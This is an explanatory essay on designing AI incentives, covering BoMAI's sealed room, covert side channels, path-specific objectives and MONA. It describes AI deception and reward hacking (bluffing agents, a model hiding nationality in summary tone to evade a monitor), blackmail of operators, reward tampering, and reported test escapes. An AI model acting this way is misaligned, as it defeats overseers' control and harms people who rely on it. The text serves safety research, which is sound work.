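The test has limits as a guide to domain boundaries. It does not compare the strength of different incentives. It describes agents that choose the best policy for their stated score, but a trained model may have picked up other tendencies. It also ignores side effects. Everitt and colleagues point out that every best policy may change X in a particular way without there being a control incentive, because no path leads from X to the score. For instance, a running prover always warms the room. The 2025 revision of Carey and colleagues' paper adds the concept of an impact incentive for variables that an agent will affect "intentionally or otherwise".

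Above all, the test needs the right diagram. Everitt and colleagues say that getting the diagram right is a challenge for causal models in general, but a milder one here because many of the arrows follow from the builders' own design choices. That is true of the arrow from the kernel's verdict to the score, which the builders wrote themselves, but much less true of the arrows they leave out. Each missing arrow is a claim that one thing cannot directly affect another, which can easily be wrong for physical equipment.

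### A room with one door

The most fully developed attempt to cut the path on the AI's side is Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter introduced it in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) and extended it in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

BoMAI is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter invented. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward. One of those hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. Since this is true, AIXI would probably come to believe it. If AIXI could then find a plan for taking over the world and controlling the key, it would carry out the plan, whatever task its builders had meant the reward to encourage.

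BoMAI works in episodes, each lasting a fixed number of steps. A human operator starts an episode from inside a sealed room, and the door locks. At each step, BoMAI prints a text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Both texts are limited in length. The computer has no connection to anything outside and runs a formally verified operating system, meaning one mathematically proven to meet its specification. No information can leave while the door is shut.

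The operator can press a button to leave early, but the computer ends the episode before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. A time limit keeps an episode from lasting forever. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it.

BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the reward of the current episode and gives no weight to later ones, which is why its inventors call it myopic. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and at step 40 BoMAI could persuade the operator to go out and buy it a faster computer. Once the operator presses the button to leave, the remaining 60 steps are worth nothing, so BoMAI would lose up to 60 points. It would gain none in return, because the episode's last reward is recorded before anyone reaches a shop.

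The same holds for any other plan that involves the outside world. In BoMAI's diagram, arrows run from its text to the operator and from the operator to the reward. Once the door is open, arrows also run from the operator to the outside world, and later back into the room. But any effects that return arrive in a later episode, whose rewards BoMAI doesn't count. No path runs from an action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode, so BoMAI has no control incentive over anything outside. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "unambitious".

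Both the wall and the short horizon are necessary. Without the wall, BoMAI could affect the outside world early in an episode and benefit before the episode ended. Without the short horizon, it would have a reason to send the operator out to do things that would benefit it in later episodes.

BoMAI's safety doesn't depend on limiting its abilities. In some episodes a second person, a mentor, chooses the actions in its place. The more BoMAI expects to learn from such an episode, the more likely one is, so the probability falls towards zero as less remains to be learned. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, because people don't learn everything they could from what they see. In their example, an operator gives BoMAI enough data about cancer to predict the effects of treatments and propose groundbreaking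 research, even if the mentor knows little about the disease.

BoMAI is almost the opposite of an AI that knows little about people. The operator reads its text and gives the reward, so BoMAI has a possible incentive to influence the operator and needs an accurate model of the operator to do well. The sealed room is meant to limit BoMAI's effects on the outside world, not its modeling of the person inside. Cohen and colleagues include the operator because some tasks, such as constructing a good argument, have no automatic test, and they don't present the operator as a safety measure. For tasks that do have such a test, a program could give the rewards.

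The theorem prover therefore suits the room very well. The Lean kernel can run on a computer inside and supply the reward before the door opens, which gives BoMAI much less reason to model anybody. The materials designer suits it badly, because the room would need a furnace, a testing machine and somebody to run them, and every experiment would have to fit within the time limit. Otherwise the operator has to score the recipe before anybody has made the alloy, so the reward depends on how strong the alloy sounds.

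### What BoMAI has to learn

The argument so far is about the real room, but BoMAI acts on its beliefs about the room. Cohen and colleagues name two ways those beliefs could differ from reality.

BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise. It starts with an enormous set of possible *world-models*, programs that predict what it will see and what reward it will get. In each episode, it plans with the model that is most probable given its experience. If that model wrongly predicts that outside events can raise the current episode's reward, BoMAI has a reason to influence those events.

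More experience would help with this gap, but not with the second. When the door opens, the episode's rewards are stored in a computer's memory, where somebody could change them later. BoMAI might consider the hypothesis that its true reward is the number the operator typed, or that it is the number the memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both hypotheses fit everything that has happened so far. But an agent that acts on the second hypothesis has a reason to care what people do to the computer after they leave the room. Cohen and colleagues conclude that good properties of a causal influence diagram don't by themselves show that the agent will behave well.

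Since experience can't separate the two hypotheses, BoMAI's designers try to settle the matter with the *prior*, the weight each model has before BoMAI has seen anything. They want the prior to favour models in which the outside world is frozen during an episode. An agent that plans with such a model has no reason to try to change the outside world, because in that model nothing outside can change until the episode is over.

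They build this preference into the kind of program that can serve as a world-model. During an episode, the program can output observations and rewards but has limited working memory; between episodes, it has unlimited memory but can't output anything. A program that treats the outside world as frozen can leave all its calculations about the outside until the episode is over. If the reward depends on later events outside, the program must work out those events in advance, within the limited memory, because it has to output the reward during the episode.

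The prior penalises that memory. Apart from a factor for the size of the program itself, each model's initial weight is proportional to

β^s

where s is the memory available during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Suppose β is 1/2, and a model in which tampering matters needs 20 more cells of memory than a frozen model that predicts equally well. Its initial weight is 1/2^20, or about a millionth, of the frozen model's. As long as both go on predicting equally well, no amount of experience changes that ratio.

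Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if the reward it predicts corresponds to a real quantity that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. By their safety theorem, as β approaches 0, the probability that the model BoMAI plans with is benign in every episode after some point approaches 1.

The theorem depends on the assumption that any non-benign model that predicts accurately enough must use more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the true environment. The intuition is that modelling the room and the changing world outside takes more memory than modelling the room alone. This is plausible for a model that simulates the outside in detail. But the definition also counts a model as non-benign if its rewards correspond to nothing recognisable in the world, and it is less clear why all such models should need extra memory.

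To show that the assumption can be tested, Cohen and colleagues looked at a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of small simulated control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they picked the smallest neural network among the entries that performed above the median. They used the width of its widest hidden layer as a stand-in for memory, and the number of variables describing the task's state for the size of the environment. Larger environments generally went with wider networks. The network for balancing a pendulum, a task with three variables, had a width of 8, and the one for a two-legged walking robot, with 24 variables, had a width of 400.

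This is weak evidence, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. A harder version of the walking task has the same 24 variables, but its smallest good network was four times as wide, so a task's difficulty matters as well as its size. The networks also control the simulated bodies, which isn't the same as predicting everything that will happen to those bodies. Finally, the tasks compared are unrelated, whereas the assumption is about an environment and a larger one that contains it. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing such nested environments as the next step and report finding no existing data on them.

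Nobody can run BoMAI, because its proofs require the true environment to be among its world-models. Nobody knows what the true environment is, so the set of models has to be vast, and BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues compare BoMAI to minimax, the rule of choosing the move whose worst outcome is best. Playing chess by using minimax to search every game to the end is impractical, but minimax came before AlphaZero, which plays superbly. They hope that builders can use the room, the short horizon and something like the prior in a practical system.

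Even for an ideal BoMAI, the theorem gives no bound on when the model becomes benign. A smaller β makes the final result more certain, but it also gives the true model less weight at the start, so BoMAI may need more evidence to find it. Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument for the period before the model becomes benign. They argue that an agent should learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards, since a mentor can demonstrate this repeatedly, but would take much longer to learn enough about a world it never sees to make elaborate plans there. That seems right for an agent that starts out ignorant, but it offers little reassurance about putting a modern language model in the room, because the model has read about the outside world before the first episode begins.

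### After the operator leaves

When the door opens, the operator leaves having read everything BoMAI printed. The theorem shows that BoMAI will not aim for any effect outside the room, but does not limit what effects occur there.

Suppose BoMAI prints the invented proof that breaks encryption. The kernel accepts it and BoMAI gets its reward. The operator then leaves and publishes the proof, and strangers start reading each other's private messages. BoMAI had no incentive to cause or prevent this. An impact penalty with the right variables would at least have registered the broken encryption, but nothing in BoMAI's objective could.

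This indifference is better than malice, because BoMAI has no reason to prefer a poisonous alloy if several harmless ones would earn the same reward. But if the reward is for strength and the poisonous alloy is slightly stronger, BoMAI will choose it. Removing the incentive to cause an effect keeps the system from searching for ways to cause it, but doesn't prevent effects that follow from doing the task well.

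The operator's judgement is another weak point. Cohen and colleagues note that BoMAI has an incentive to give a convincing answer, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell whether it is. They think people could deal with this by trial and error. If an answer turns out to be wrong, a better-informed team can go in to judge the next proposal, then ask BoMAI for the best argument against it in the following episode. They consider such experiments acceptable because a deceptive answer is not in itself a dangerous failure. But the danger depends on what people do with the answer. A false proof wastes a few months, but a wrong claim that a powder is harmless could injure the people who handle it before anyone discovers the mistake.

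Two variants of BoMAI aim at correct answers more directly. In the first, two agents argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question in front of the operator, and both lose if the door opens before they finish. The second instead rewards the agent according to how well the operator can predict events after reading its output. Both variants still need the room, because without it a debater could try to control how the debate is decided, and the agent in the second variant could gain by replacing the operator with someone better at predicting.

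Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously than wrong answers. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and because its objective gives no weight to what happens outside, it would have no reason to withdraw the threat. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, "knowingly or unknowingly", so the threat is empty if the operator does nothing after leaving the room. They add that BoMAI could probably make more credible threats than a global catastrophe. The first reply works for an operator who recognises the threat, but it helps less if the operator has become BoMAI's agent without knowing it. Doing nothing also means discarding the answer the operator went into the room to get.

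### Routes that nobody intended

All of this assumes that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator. A *side channel* is an unintended route by which a system affects or senses the world. If BoMAI had one that led out of the room and back within a single episode, the diagram would be wrong and BoMAI would have a reason to influence the outside world.

Computer scientists studied such routes long before anyone proposed to box an AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. Restricting which files the program can read doesn't prevent this, because the program needs the data to do its work. The customer can see a wrong answer and complain, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

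Lampson sorts the routes into three classes. *Storage channels* are places the program can write to and another program can read, such as a temporary file. *Legitimate channels* have a proper purpose but can carry extra information. His example is the bill for the program's services, which the owner has to see and whose amount could encode some of the data. *Covert channels* were never meant to carry information. For example, a program can vary its workload, which changes the speed of the whole computer, and another program can detect the change.

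Covert channels can be very slow, but Lampson points out that a program with a suitable code can send a message reliably through any effect it has on the computer, however small. This makes it hard to catch side channels with an impact penalty, because a barely measurable change in a computer's speed can carry a password.

Lampson considers several rules for confining a program. Total isolation, which forbids the program to call any other program, would be enough but is impractical, since even reading a file involves the operating system. A weaker rule allows calls to programs that are either trusted or confined themselves. He proposes *masking* legitimate and covert channels, which means letting the customer decide what goes into them. The customer fixes the bill in advance, as a company does with a purchase order, and the operating system slows the program down or adds meaningless activity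 to make its visible behaviour match what the customer specified. This can be inefficient, so a customer who can tolerate a small leak might prefer to put an upper bound on how much information each channel can carry.

A proof is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense. If the prover can produce 1,024 valid proofs of a theorem, its choice among them can carry ten bits of information unrelated to the theorem, and the kernel will accept any of them. A builder could mask some of this information by rewriting every proof with standard names and a standard layout. Releasing only the kernel's verdict would reduce the channel to one bit, but mathematicians would then know that the theorem was true without knowing why. The designer's output is harder to mask, because a recipe contains temperatures, times and quantities, and a chemist can't easily tell which digits the chemistry requires.

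All of Lampson's remedies depend on knowing what the channels are. He expects an operating system to have a surprisingly large but finite number of them, and he doubts there is any rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system. His own examples were all the kinds he could think of. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI models under test had reached real computer systems outside the test, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026).

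Lampson's leaks involve a dishonest owner who knows where to look for the message, but a side channel can also appear when nobody wants one. *The Evolved Radio*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an experiment in which a program bred electronic circuits by trial and error. Each circuit had ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, at 25,000 cycles per second. The program built each candidate in real hardware, measured its output for two thousandths of a second and kept the circuits with the highest scores. Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target.

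Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They picked up radio signals from nearby PCs, using the copper tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, and amplified them. The measurement was so short that these signals were steady enough to score well. The researchers had rewarded strong output even when it was only noise, because otherwise evolution had nothing to start from, and this favoured circuits that amplified.

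Other circuits came to depend on laboratory equipment. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed to ground through it. Despite good power supplies and extensive filtering, others oscillated only until a soldering iron on a nearby workbench was disconnected from the mains. Bird and Layzell conclude that this kind of search may exploit any physical property that can influence how a circuit behaves.

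Anyone drawing a causal influence diagram of this experiment beforehand would have included the transistors, the switches and the score, but would have had no reason to draw an arrow from a computer on another desk. The search found the aerial because a circuit that used it scored higher. The circuits had no plan or model of radio, so limiting what a system knows to one domain would not have prevented this.

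The radio only received signals. A channel that brings information into the room does not by itself give BoMAI a reason to change the world, because the path also has to run outwards. Such a channel would matter more to a builder who relies on the system's ignorance, since a prover that can sense the equipment around it is receiving data about what people are doing.

Bird and Layzell also argue that new senses of this kind can't practically arise in a simulation, where the programmer has to specify in advance every way an agent can interact with its surroundings. They meant this as a drawback, but it is an advantage for a domain-limited system such as the prover, which builders can train and score entirely on files. Voltages and radio waves then make no difference to the result as long as the computer works properly. A materials designer that learns from laboratory measurements, however,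 is in the same position as the evolved circuits. If a nearby furnace disturbs the instrument and raises the reading, the designer may learn to request recipes that keep the furnace running.

In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues design a room for BoMAI to guard against physical side channels. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded, in order, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The computer sits in the wall of the inner concrete box, so the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass. If the pressure rises in either vacuum during an episode, the computer's memory is erased and explosives destroy the installation. Cohen and colleagues put the risk to the operator well below that of a coal miner or an astronaut, and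 the cost within the budget of a large company.

To argue that no information gets out of the glass box, Cohen and colleagues assume that information can cross space only by waves in matter, such as sound, by pieces of matter, by light or by gravitational waves. They also assume that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction with only a body and clothes, and can't control the emission of any particles that pass through glass. They then address each carrier. Sound is the hardest to block, because something solid has to hold up the box. They propose to cancel vibrations along the support and bury the rest in random noise. A person's movements make gravitational waves far too weak to detect with any known material. The operator could in principle signal by blocking neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, but a human body stops only about one every few years.

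They claim only that engineers could keep the information that escapes during an episode below a chosen number of bits, which is the less demanding option that Lampson described. The guarantee assumes that the room blocks every known carrier of information, and it depends on the list of carriers being complete. Lampson faced the same problem with operating systems, but the list of physical carriers is much shorter, and generations of experiments support it. The assumption is reasonable for a concrete room with vacuum layers, but would be a poor one for an ordinary data centre, where cables, cooling systems and maintenance staff pass through the walls all day.

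## Counting only the effects that travel along chosen paths

A sealed room like BoMAI's would block some paths that an AI that designs materials needs. Its builders might want to block only the path through the beliefs of the people who decide whether a recipe is safe to try, and keep the path through the furnace. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the most exact account of how to do this. A *path-specific objective* credits an action only for effects that reach the score along permitted paths.

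### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues split the state of the world into a robust part and a delicate part. A *delicate* variable is both *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The designers of a recommender system would struggle to specify which beliefs its users ought to hold, and a system that set out to change those beliefs could do a lot of damage.

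They list five reasons why a variable might be subtle:

- Its values may have no well-defined ethical order, or it may be unethical to write one into a machine. People's preferences and political views are like this.
- An order may exist, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it.
- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward. If the variable is the hardware that computes the reward, an agent that alters the hardware may also remove the penalty for altering it.
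- The law may forbid the reward. A trading system that earns more by deliberately moving a price may be manipulating the market.
- The designers may want to keep roles apart. A judge may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences, and an agent may have to ignore a measure of its own performance that another agent relies on.

Later work supports the first reason. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose preferences an AI can change. The same event can then score well by the preferences a person had before it and badly by the ones they have afterwards. The paper compares eight natural ways of choosing an objective in that setting. Each either risks allowing undesirable influence or makes the system impractically cautious.

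Leaving a delicate variable out of the reward doesn't protect it, as with the prover that cultivates its reputation. Farquhar and colleagues therefore try to remove the system's incentive to influence the variable.

That makes the variable safe only if it is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a variable that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Similarly, a program that makes people type a folder's name before deleting it makes accidental deletion rare but does not stop a vandal. A path-specific objective removes the system's incentive to manipulate the variable, but relies on the variable to withstand accidental influence.

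### Scoring an action as if it had left the delicate variables alone

Let a be an action the agent is considering, ā a default action that the designers have picked, and Z the delicate variables. An ordinary agent looks for the action with the highest total reward, including whatever reward comes from changing Z. A path-specific agent maximises

U(a, Z_ā)

which is the total reward if the agent does a while the delicate variables evolve as they would have under ā. Because Z_ā is the same whichever action the agent considers, the agent earns nothing by changing Z. On the causal influence diagram, this amounts to deleting the arrows that lead from the agent's actions, directly or through the robust state, into Z. No path then runs from the decision through Z to the score, so the agent has no control incentive over Z. It also has no reason to avoid changing Z, whereas an impact penalty would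 charge it for the change.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns 0 and clears the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, takes the short path and earns 10.

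Suppose the designers mark the person's position as delicate and score every plan as if the person stayed put. Barging and then trying the short path earns 0, since the person is assumed to be still in the way. The long path earns 1, so the path-specific agent takes it. Designers who had foreseen the problem could have given barging a penalty of 11, which would have reduced the ordinary agent's plan to −1. The path-specific agent makes the choice that this penalty would have required, even though nobody has added it to the reward.

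The agent still responds to where the person is. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the next calculation starts from there, and the agent takes the short path for 10. The same thing happens if the agent makes a random move and barges by accident.

The protection is also weak. Barging and then taking the long path earns 1 as well, so the agent prefers to leave the person alone only if delay carries a small penalty.

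In this example the default is obvious. For harder cases, Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate variables would have evolved:

- A *policy baseline* imagines that a trustworthy policy had made the decisions and works out what would have happened to the delicate variables. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
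- A *state baseline* skips the policy and uses a rule for how the delicate variables tend to change by themselves. It works if the designers know that tendency.
- A *fixed state* holds the variables at a recorded value, such as the one they had at the start. It works if the designers can measure them and expect little change.

Whichever they use, the estimate must not depend on what the agent does, even indirectly, or the path they have just deleted comes back.

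### The reviewers of a new alloy

Suppose the materials designer can propose a cast alloy with a strength of 60 or a powder-based one with a strength of 100. It earns the alloy's strength if a panel of reviewers lets the laboratory make it, and 0 otherwise. The reviewers are wary of powders, so they would approve the cast alloy with probability 0.9 and the powder alloy with probability 0.2. The designer can also attach an essay that makes them less wary, which would raise the chance for the powder alloy to 0.8. The default action is to propose the cast alloy without an essay. With these invented numbers, the expected scores depend on what the builders mark as delicate:

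| Proposal | Nothing delicate | Wariness delicate | Verdict delicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast alloy | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Powder alloy | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| Powder alloy with essay | 80 | 20 | 90 |

An ordinary designer sends the powder alloy with the essay. If the builders mark the reviewers' wariness as delicate, the essay no longer adds to the score, and the designer proposes the cast alloy. The calculation doesn't require a judgment about how wary the reviewers ought to be, and its result would be the same whether the powder were harmless or deadly. This is an advantage because the right level of wariness for a powder that doesn't exist yet may be unknown.

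The same indifference has a drawback. If the powder is harmless and the reviewers think otherwise, the designer has no reason to correct them, because the effects of an honest explanation would travel along the same path as those of a misleading one.

The last column shows what happens if the builders mark too much as delicate, including the verdict itself. The designer then scores every proposal as if the reviewers had judged the default one, which they approve nine times out of ten. It therefore ignores their objections to the powder alloy and proposes it, and the real reviewers reject it four times out of five.

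Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, found a related failure in a small test that trained agents on two games. In one game, a player who is strong nine times out of ten chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent sees the choice and decides whether to attack. Other things being equal, a weak player prefers to retreat. But it scores only 1 if it retreats and is attacked, and 2 if it defends, because the opponent then assumes it is strong and doesn't attack. An ordinary agent learns to bluff by defending when it is weak. When the researchers cut the path from the player's choice to the opponent's, the agent learned to defend only when it was strong.

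In the other game, the agent knows a hidden number and earns points only through another player's bet on it. After the same cut, the agent learned nothing because every policy was equally good. A second method found the best honest policy in both games. It starts from a policy known to be honest and replaces it only with better ones that pass a test for deception. But the test needs an exact definition of deception and has to check every possible situation, which is practical only in games this small.

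To get the middle column of the table, the builders had to decide that wariness was delicate and the verdict was not. They also had to model what wary reviewers do, which is where the 0.2 comes from. Over a longer project, they would need to model how the wariness would have changed without the designer's influence. They could interview the reviewers at the start and hold the answers fixed, but the answers would go out of date if a powder fire at another plant frightened everyone. They could assume that wariness fades a little with every quiet month. Or they could simulate a year in which the reviewers received only plain data sheets, which would require a far more detailed model of the reviewers than the other two options.

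A theorem prover scored by the Lean kernel needs this method only if its score adds up theorems over many years. The builders could then mark mathematicians' opinion of the prover as delicate and calculate its future budget from a default opinion. To set that default, somebody would have to estimate what mathematicians would have thought of a prover that didn't try to impress them.

### Worlds that nobody can observe

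Researchers can estimate a path-specific effect by experiment when an action has only one step to take effect, but usually not when it has several. Suppose the designer's first recipe gives the laboratory a useful sample. The sample makes later alloys easier to produce, which should count, but it also impresses the reviewers, which shouldn't. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to observe a second round in which the laboratory has the sample but the reviewers behave as if it didn't, and no trial can produce that. The same problem arises whenever an action changes something that then affects the score along both a permitted path and a forbidden one.

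A simulation avoids this problem. The researchers can run it once with the default action, record the reviewers' beliefs, and then run it again with the real action while replaying the recorded beliefs. Outside a simulation, they need further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the estimates will sometimes be inaccurate, but point out that an agent trained on any of these estimates still has no path to the score through the delicate variables.

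That reassurance holds only within the model the agent is trained on, and some errors in that model can bring the manipulation back. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) uses an example to criticize an earlier design by Carey and colleagues, which rewards a recommender for the clicks it would have received if its users' opinions hadn't changed. In the example, a mobile game is designed to sell its players expensive items. It matches a new player against a much better one who carries a flashy mace. The new player loses, concludes that the mace was the reason, and buys one, although a cheaper sword is just as good.

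The game's designers mark the player's ranking of the weapons as delicate and have the system predict purchases from the original ranking. But the match has also begun to teach the player how to fight with a mace. The system now has to predict what a player would buy after learning about maces without coming to overrate them. It has no data on such a player, because the two changes always happen together, so past sales fit two explanations equally well. If the system attributes those sales to the ranking, it predicts that the player will buy the sword, and it gains nothing from the unfair match. If it attributes them to the player's knowledge, it predicts that the player will buy the mace, and it carries on as before.

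More data may not resolve this. The few players who learn about maces without overrating them may be unusual in other ways. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores a weapon's power and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then apply what it learned from the artist to everybody.

In the discussion below the post, someone replying on behalf of the incentive researchers agrees that removing a control incentive doesn't protect a variable from side effects. The researchers had renamed the concept an *instrumental* control incentive to make this clearer. Armstrong answers that the problem is worse than side effects, since the system can learn to act exactly as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. He is right about the mace example. Another commenter shows that the designers could also mark the player's knowledge as delicate, but every variable they mark leaves the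 system less able to do its job. The materials designer has the same problem if its essay makes reviewers less wary and also teaches them to handle powders safely, because the builders would want to block the first effect and keep the second.

### Preferences that drift anyway

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender system from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, a neural network sees a sample of users and chooses an article for each one. It earns 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Users who click become more loyal, so they appear more often. All users become slightly more interested in whatever they have just seen.

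Twenty such environments run side by side for 2,000 steps. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. This favours networks that have made their users easier to predict, even if no single network was trained to do so. Farquhar and colleagues marked the users' preferences as delicate and changed only the score that decides which networks to copy. They calculated this score as if preferences had followed one of three defaults: staying as they were at the start (the fixed state), drifting slightly towards each user's favourite topic (the state baseline), or responding to random recommendations (the policy baseline).

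Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. The recommendations stayed about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. A rival method from Krueger and colleagues, which keeps moving the networks between environments, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it.

None of the three versions stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, because users in this simulation become more interested in anything they see. Accurate recommendations caused more because they showed people the same topics repeatedly. Preferences here are not stable, and removing the incentive to change them still leaves every change that results from doing the job well. This is good evidence that the method does what its inventors claim in a world whose rules they know completely,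 but it provides little evidence about how much drift would remain with real users, whose tastes follow no such simple rule.

The result also depends on what they chose not to protect. They treated loyalty as robust, reasoning that a system may fairly win loyal users by serving them well, and loyalties drifted as fast as before. But Krueger and colleagues describe a less fair way to gain from a changed audience, in which an outlet publishes inflammatory material that may attract people with extreme views and drive moderate readers away. This may improve a recommender's measured performance, and a path-specific objective that protects only preferences does not remove the incentive.

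Stability is hard to establish in general, because one bad example disproves it but no number of good ones can prove it. Farquhar and colleagues think it is a reasonable assumption for parts of a system that engineers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand pressure from many sides, such as political preferences. They also give a reason to doubt that political preferences are stable, which is that the content a person finds most interesting might happen to radicalise them. The alloy reviewers may not be stable either, since they will probably worry less about the next powder recipe after a hundred uneventful ones, even if no essay ever tried to reassure them.

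Besides stability, Farquhar and colleagues name four practical obstacles. Designers have to draw the right causal graph, estimate effects they can't measure, at least partly observe things like beliefs, and decide which variables are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call the last of these a complicated ethical decision.

### An earlier proposal to ignore a channel

Six years earlier, Jessica Taylor had published a simpler form of the idea, which she credited to Chris Olah. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) considers an AI whose action affects an outcome C, partly through some channel B. The AI should choose the action that gives the best C while ignoring whatever the action does to B. For example, B might be the program that computes the AI's reward, which the AI would then have no incentive to rewrite.

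Taylor's default is the AI's own behaviour. Let d be the mix of actions the AI really follows, meaning how often it takes each one, and let d′ be some alternative. The value of the alternative is

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)]

where B results from an action drawn from d, and C results from that B together with a separate action drawn from d′. The AI's mix is optimal if no alternative has a higher value. Taylor shows that an optimal mix always exists.

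The resulting policy can be strange. In a game like Taylor's but with only two actions, the AI can shut down or make ten paperclips, and a person will press a shutdown button if the AI makes paperclips. If the button is not pressed, the AI scores one point per paperclip. If it is pressed, the AI scores 10 for having shut down and 0 for having made paperclips. An AI that always shuts down will find the button unpressed and, treating the button as fixed, would rather make paperclips. An AI that always makes paperclips will find the button pressed and would rather shut down. The only policy that is optimal by its own standard is to do each half the time. The AI then calculates that both actions are worth 5 on average, but its real score is always 0, because the button is pressed whenever it makes paperclips and unpressed whenever it shuts down.

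Path-specific objectives avoid this circle because the designers choose the default in advance. They also handle decisions made over many steps, where Taylor's rule runs into trouble. In a ten-step version of the game, Taylor looked for a variant of her rule that would stop the AI from making more paperclips after someone pressed the button, but she couldn't find one that the AI would have reason to keep.

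A commenter on the post raises another problem. Suppose the AI sees a coin land before it acts, and somebody will press the button if and only if the coin shows heads. Under the commenter's extension of Taylor's rule, the AI ignores the coin because its calculation treats the button as independent of the coin. We would like the AI to prepare for whether the button will be pressed without trying to influence it. A fixed-state baseline can't allow this, but a policy baseline can, because its forecast starts from the current state of the world, which includes the coin.

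Taylor also expected B to be hard to define precisely in any practical application. The mace example, from five years later, illustrates that difficulty.

### Ignoring the future instead of a variable

Researchers have since mostly looked for ways to do without a full causal graph. One recent method sorts influences by whether they should affect a language model's answer. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) want a model to change its answer when a user offers real evidence, but not when the user merely sounds confident. Their test questions have known correct probabilities, and the same disagreement from a user counts as evidence or as pressure depending only on how reliable the question says the user is. They then adjust the model's internal activity, using the answer it would have given without the pressure as a reference. As in a path-specific objective, a hypothetical default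 replaces the forbidden influence. But this method protects the model's answer from the user's pressure, whereas Farquhar and colleagues want to protect the user's beliefs from the model's influence.

Another approach ignores all later effects, whatever variables they pass through. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It is meant for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and it addresses *multi-step reward hacking*, where a system earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would reject if they understood it. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow. MONA credits it only with

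r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward for that step, and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

MONA therefore doesn't need a list of delicate variables or a model of how they would have evolved. A causal influence diagram confirms that at each step the system has a control incentive over the current reward and approval, but not over any later state or reward. For example, if an AI materials designer proposes and tests one alloy per step, it gains nothing by making the reviewers more lenient this month so that they will approve a riskier alloy next month.

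The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, so its code scored well on them but badly on better tests withheld from the model. MONA produced lower scores during training but better code.

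In the second setting, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an identical English applicant's with suspicion, and the monitor checking for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. With MONA, the model scored about 70% and ignored nationality.

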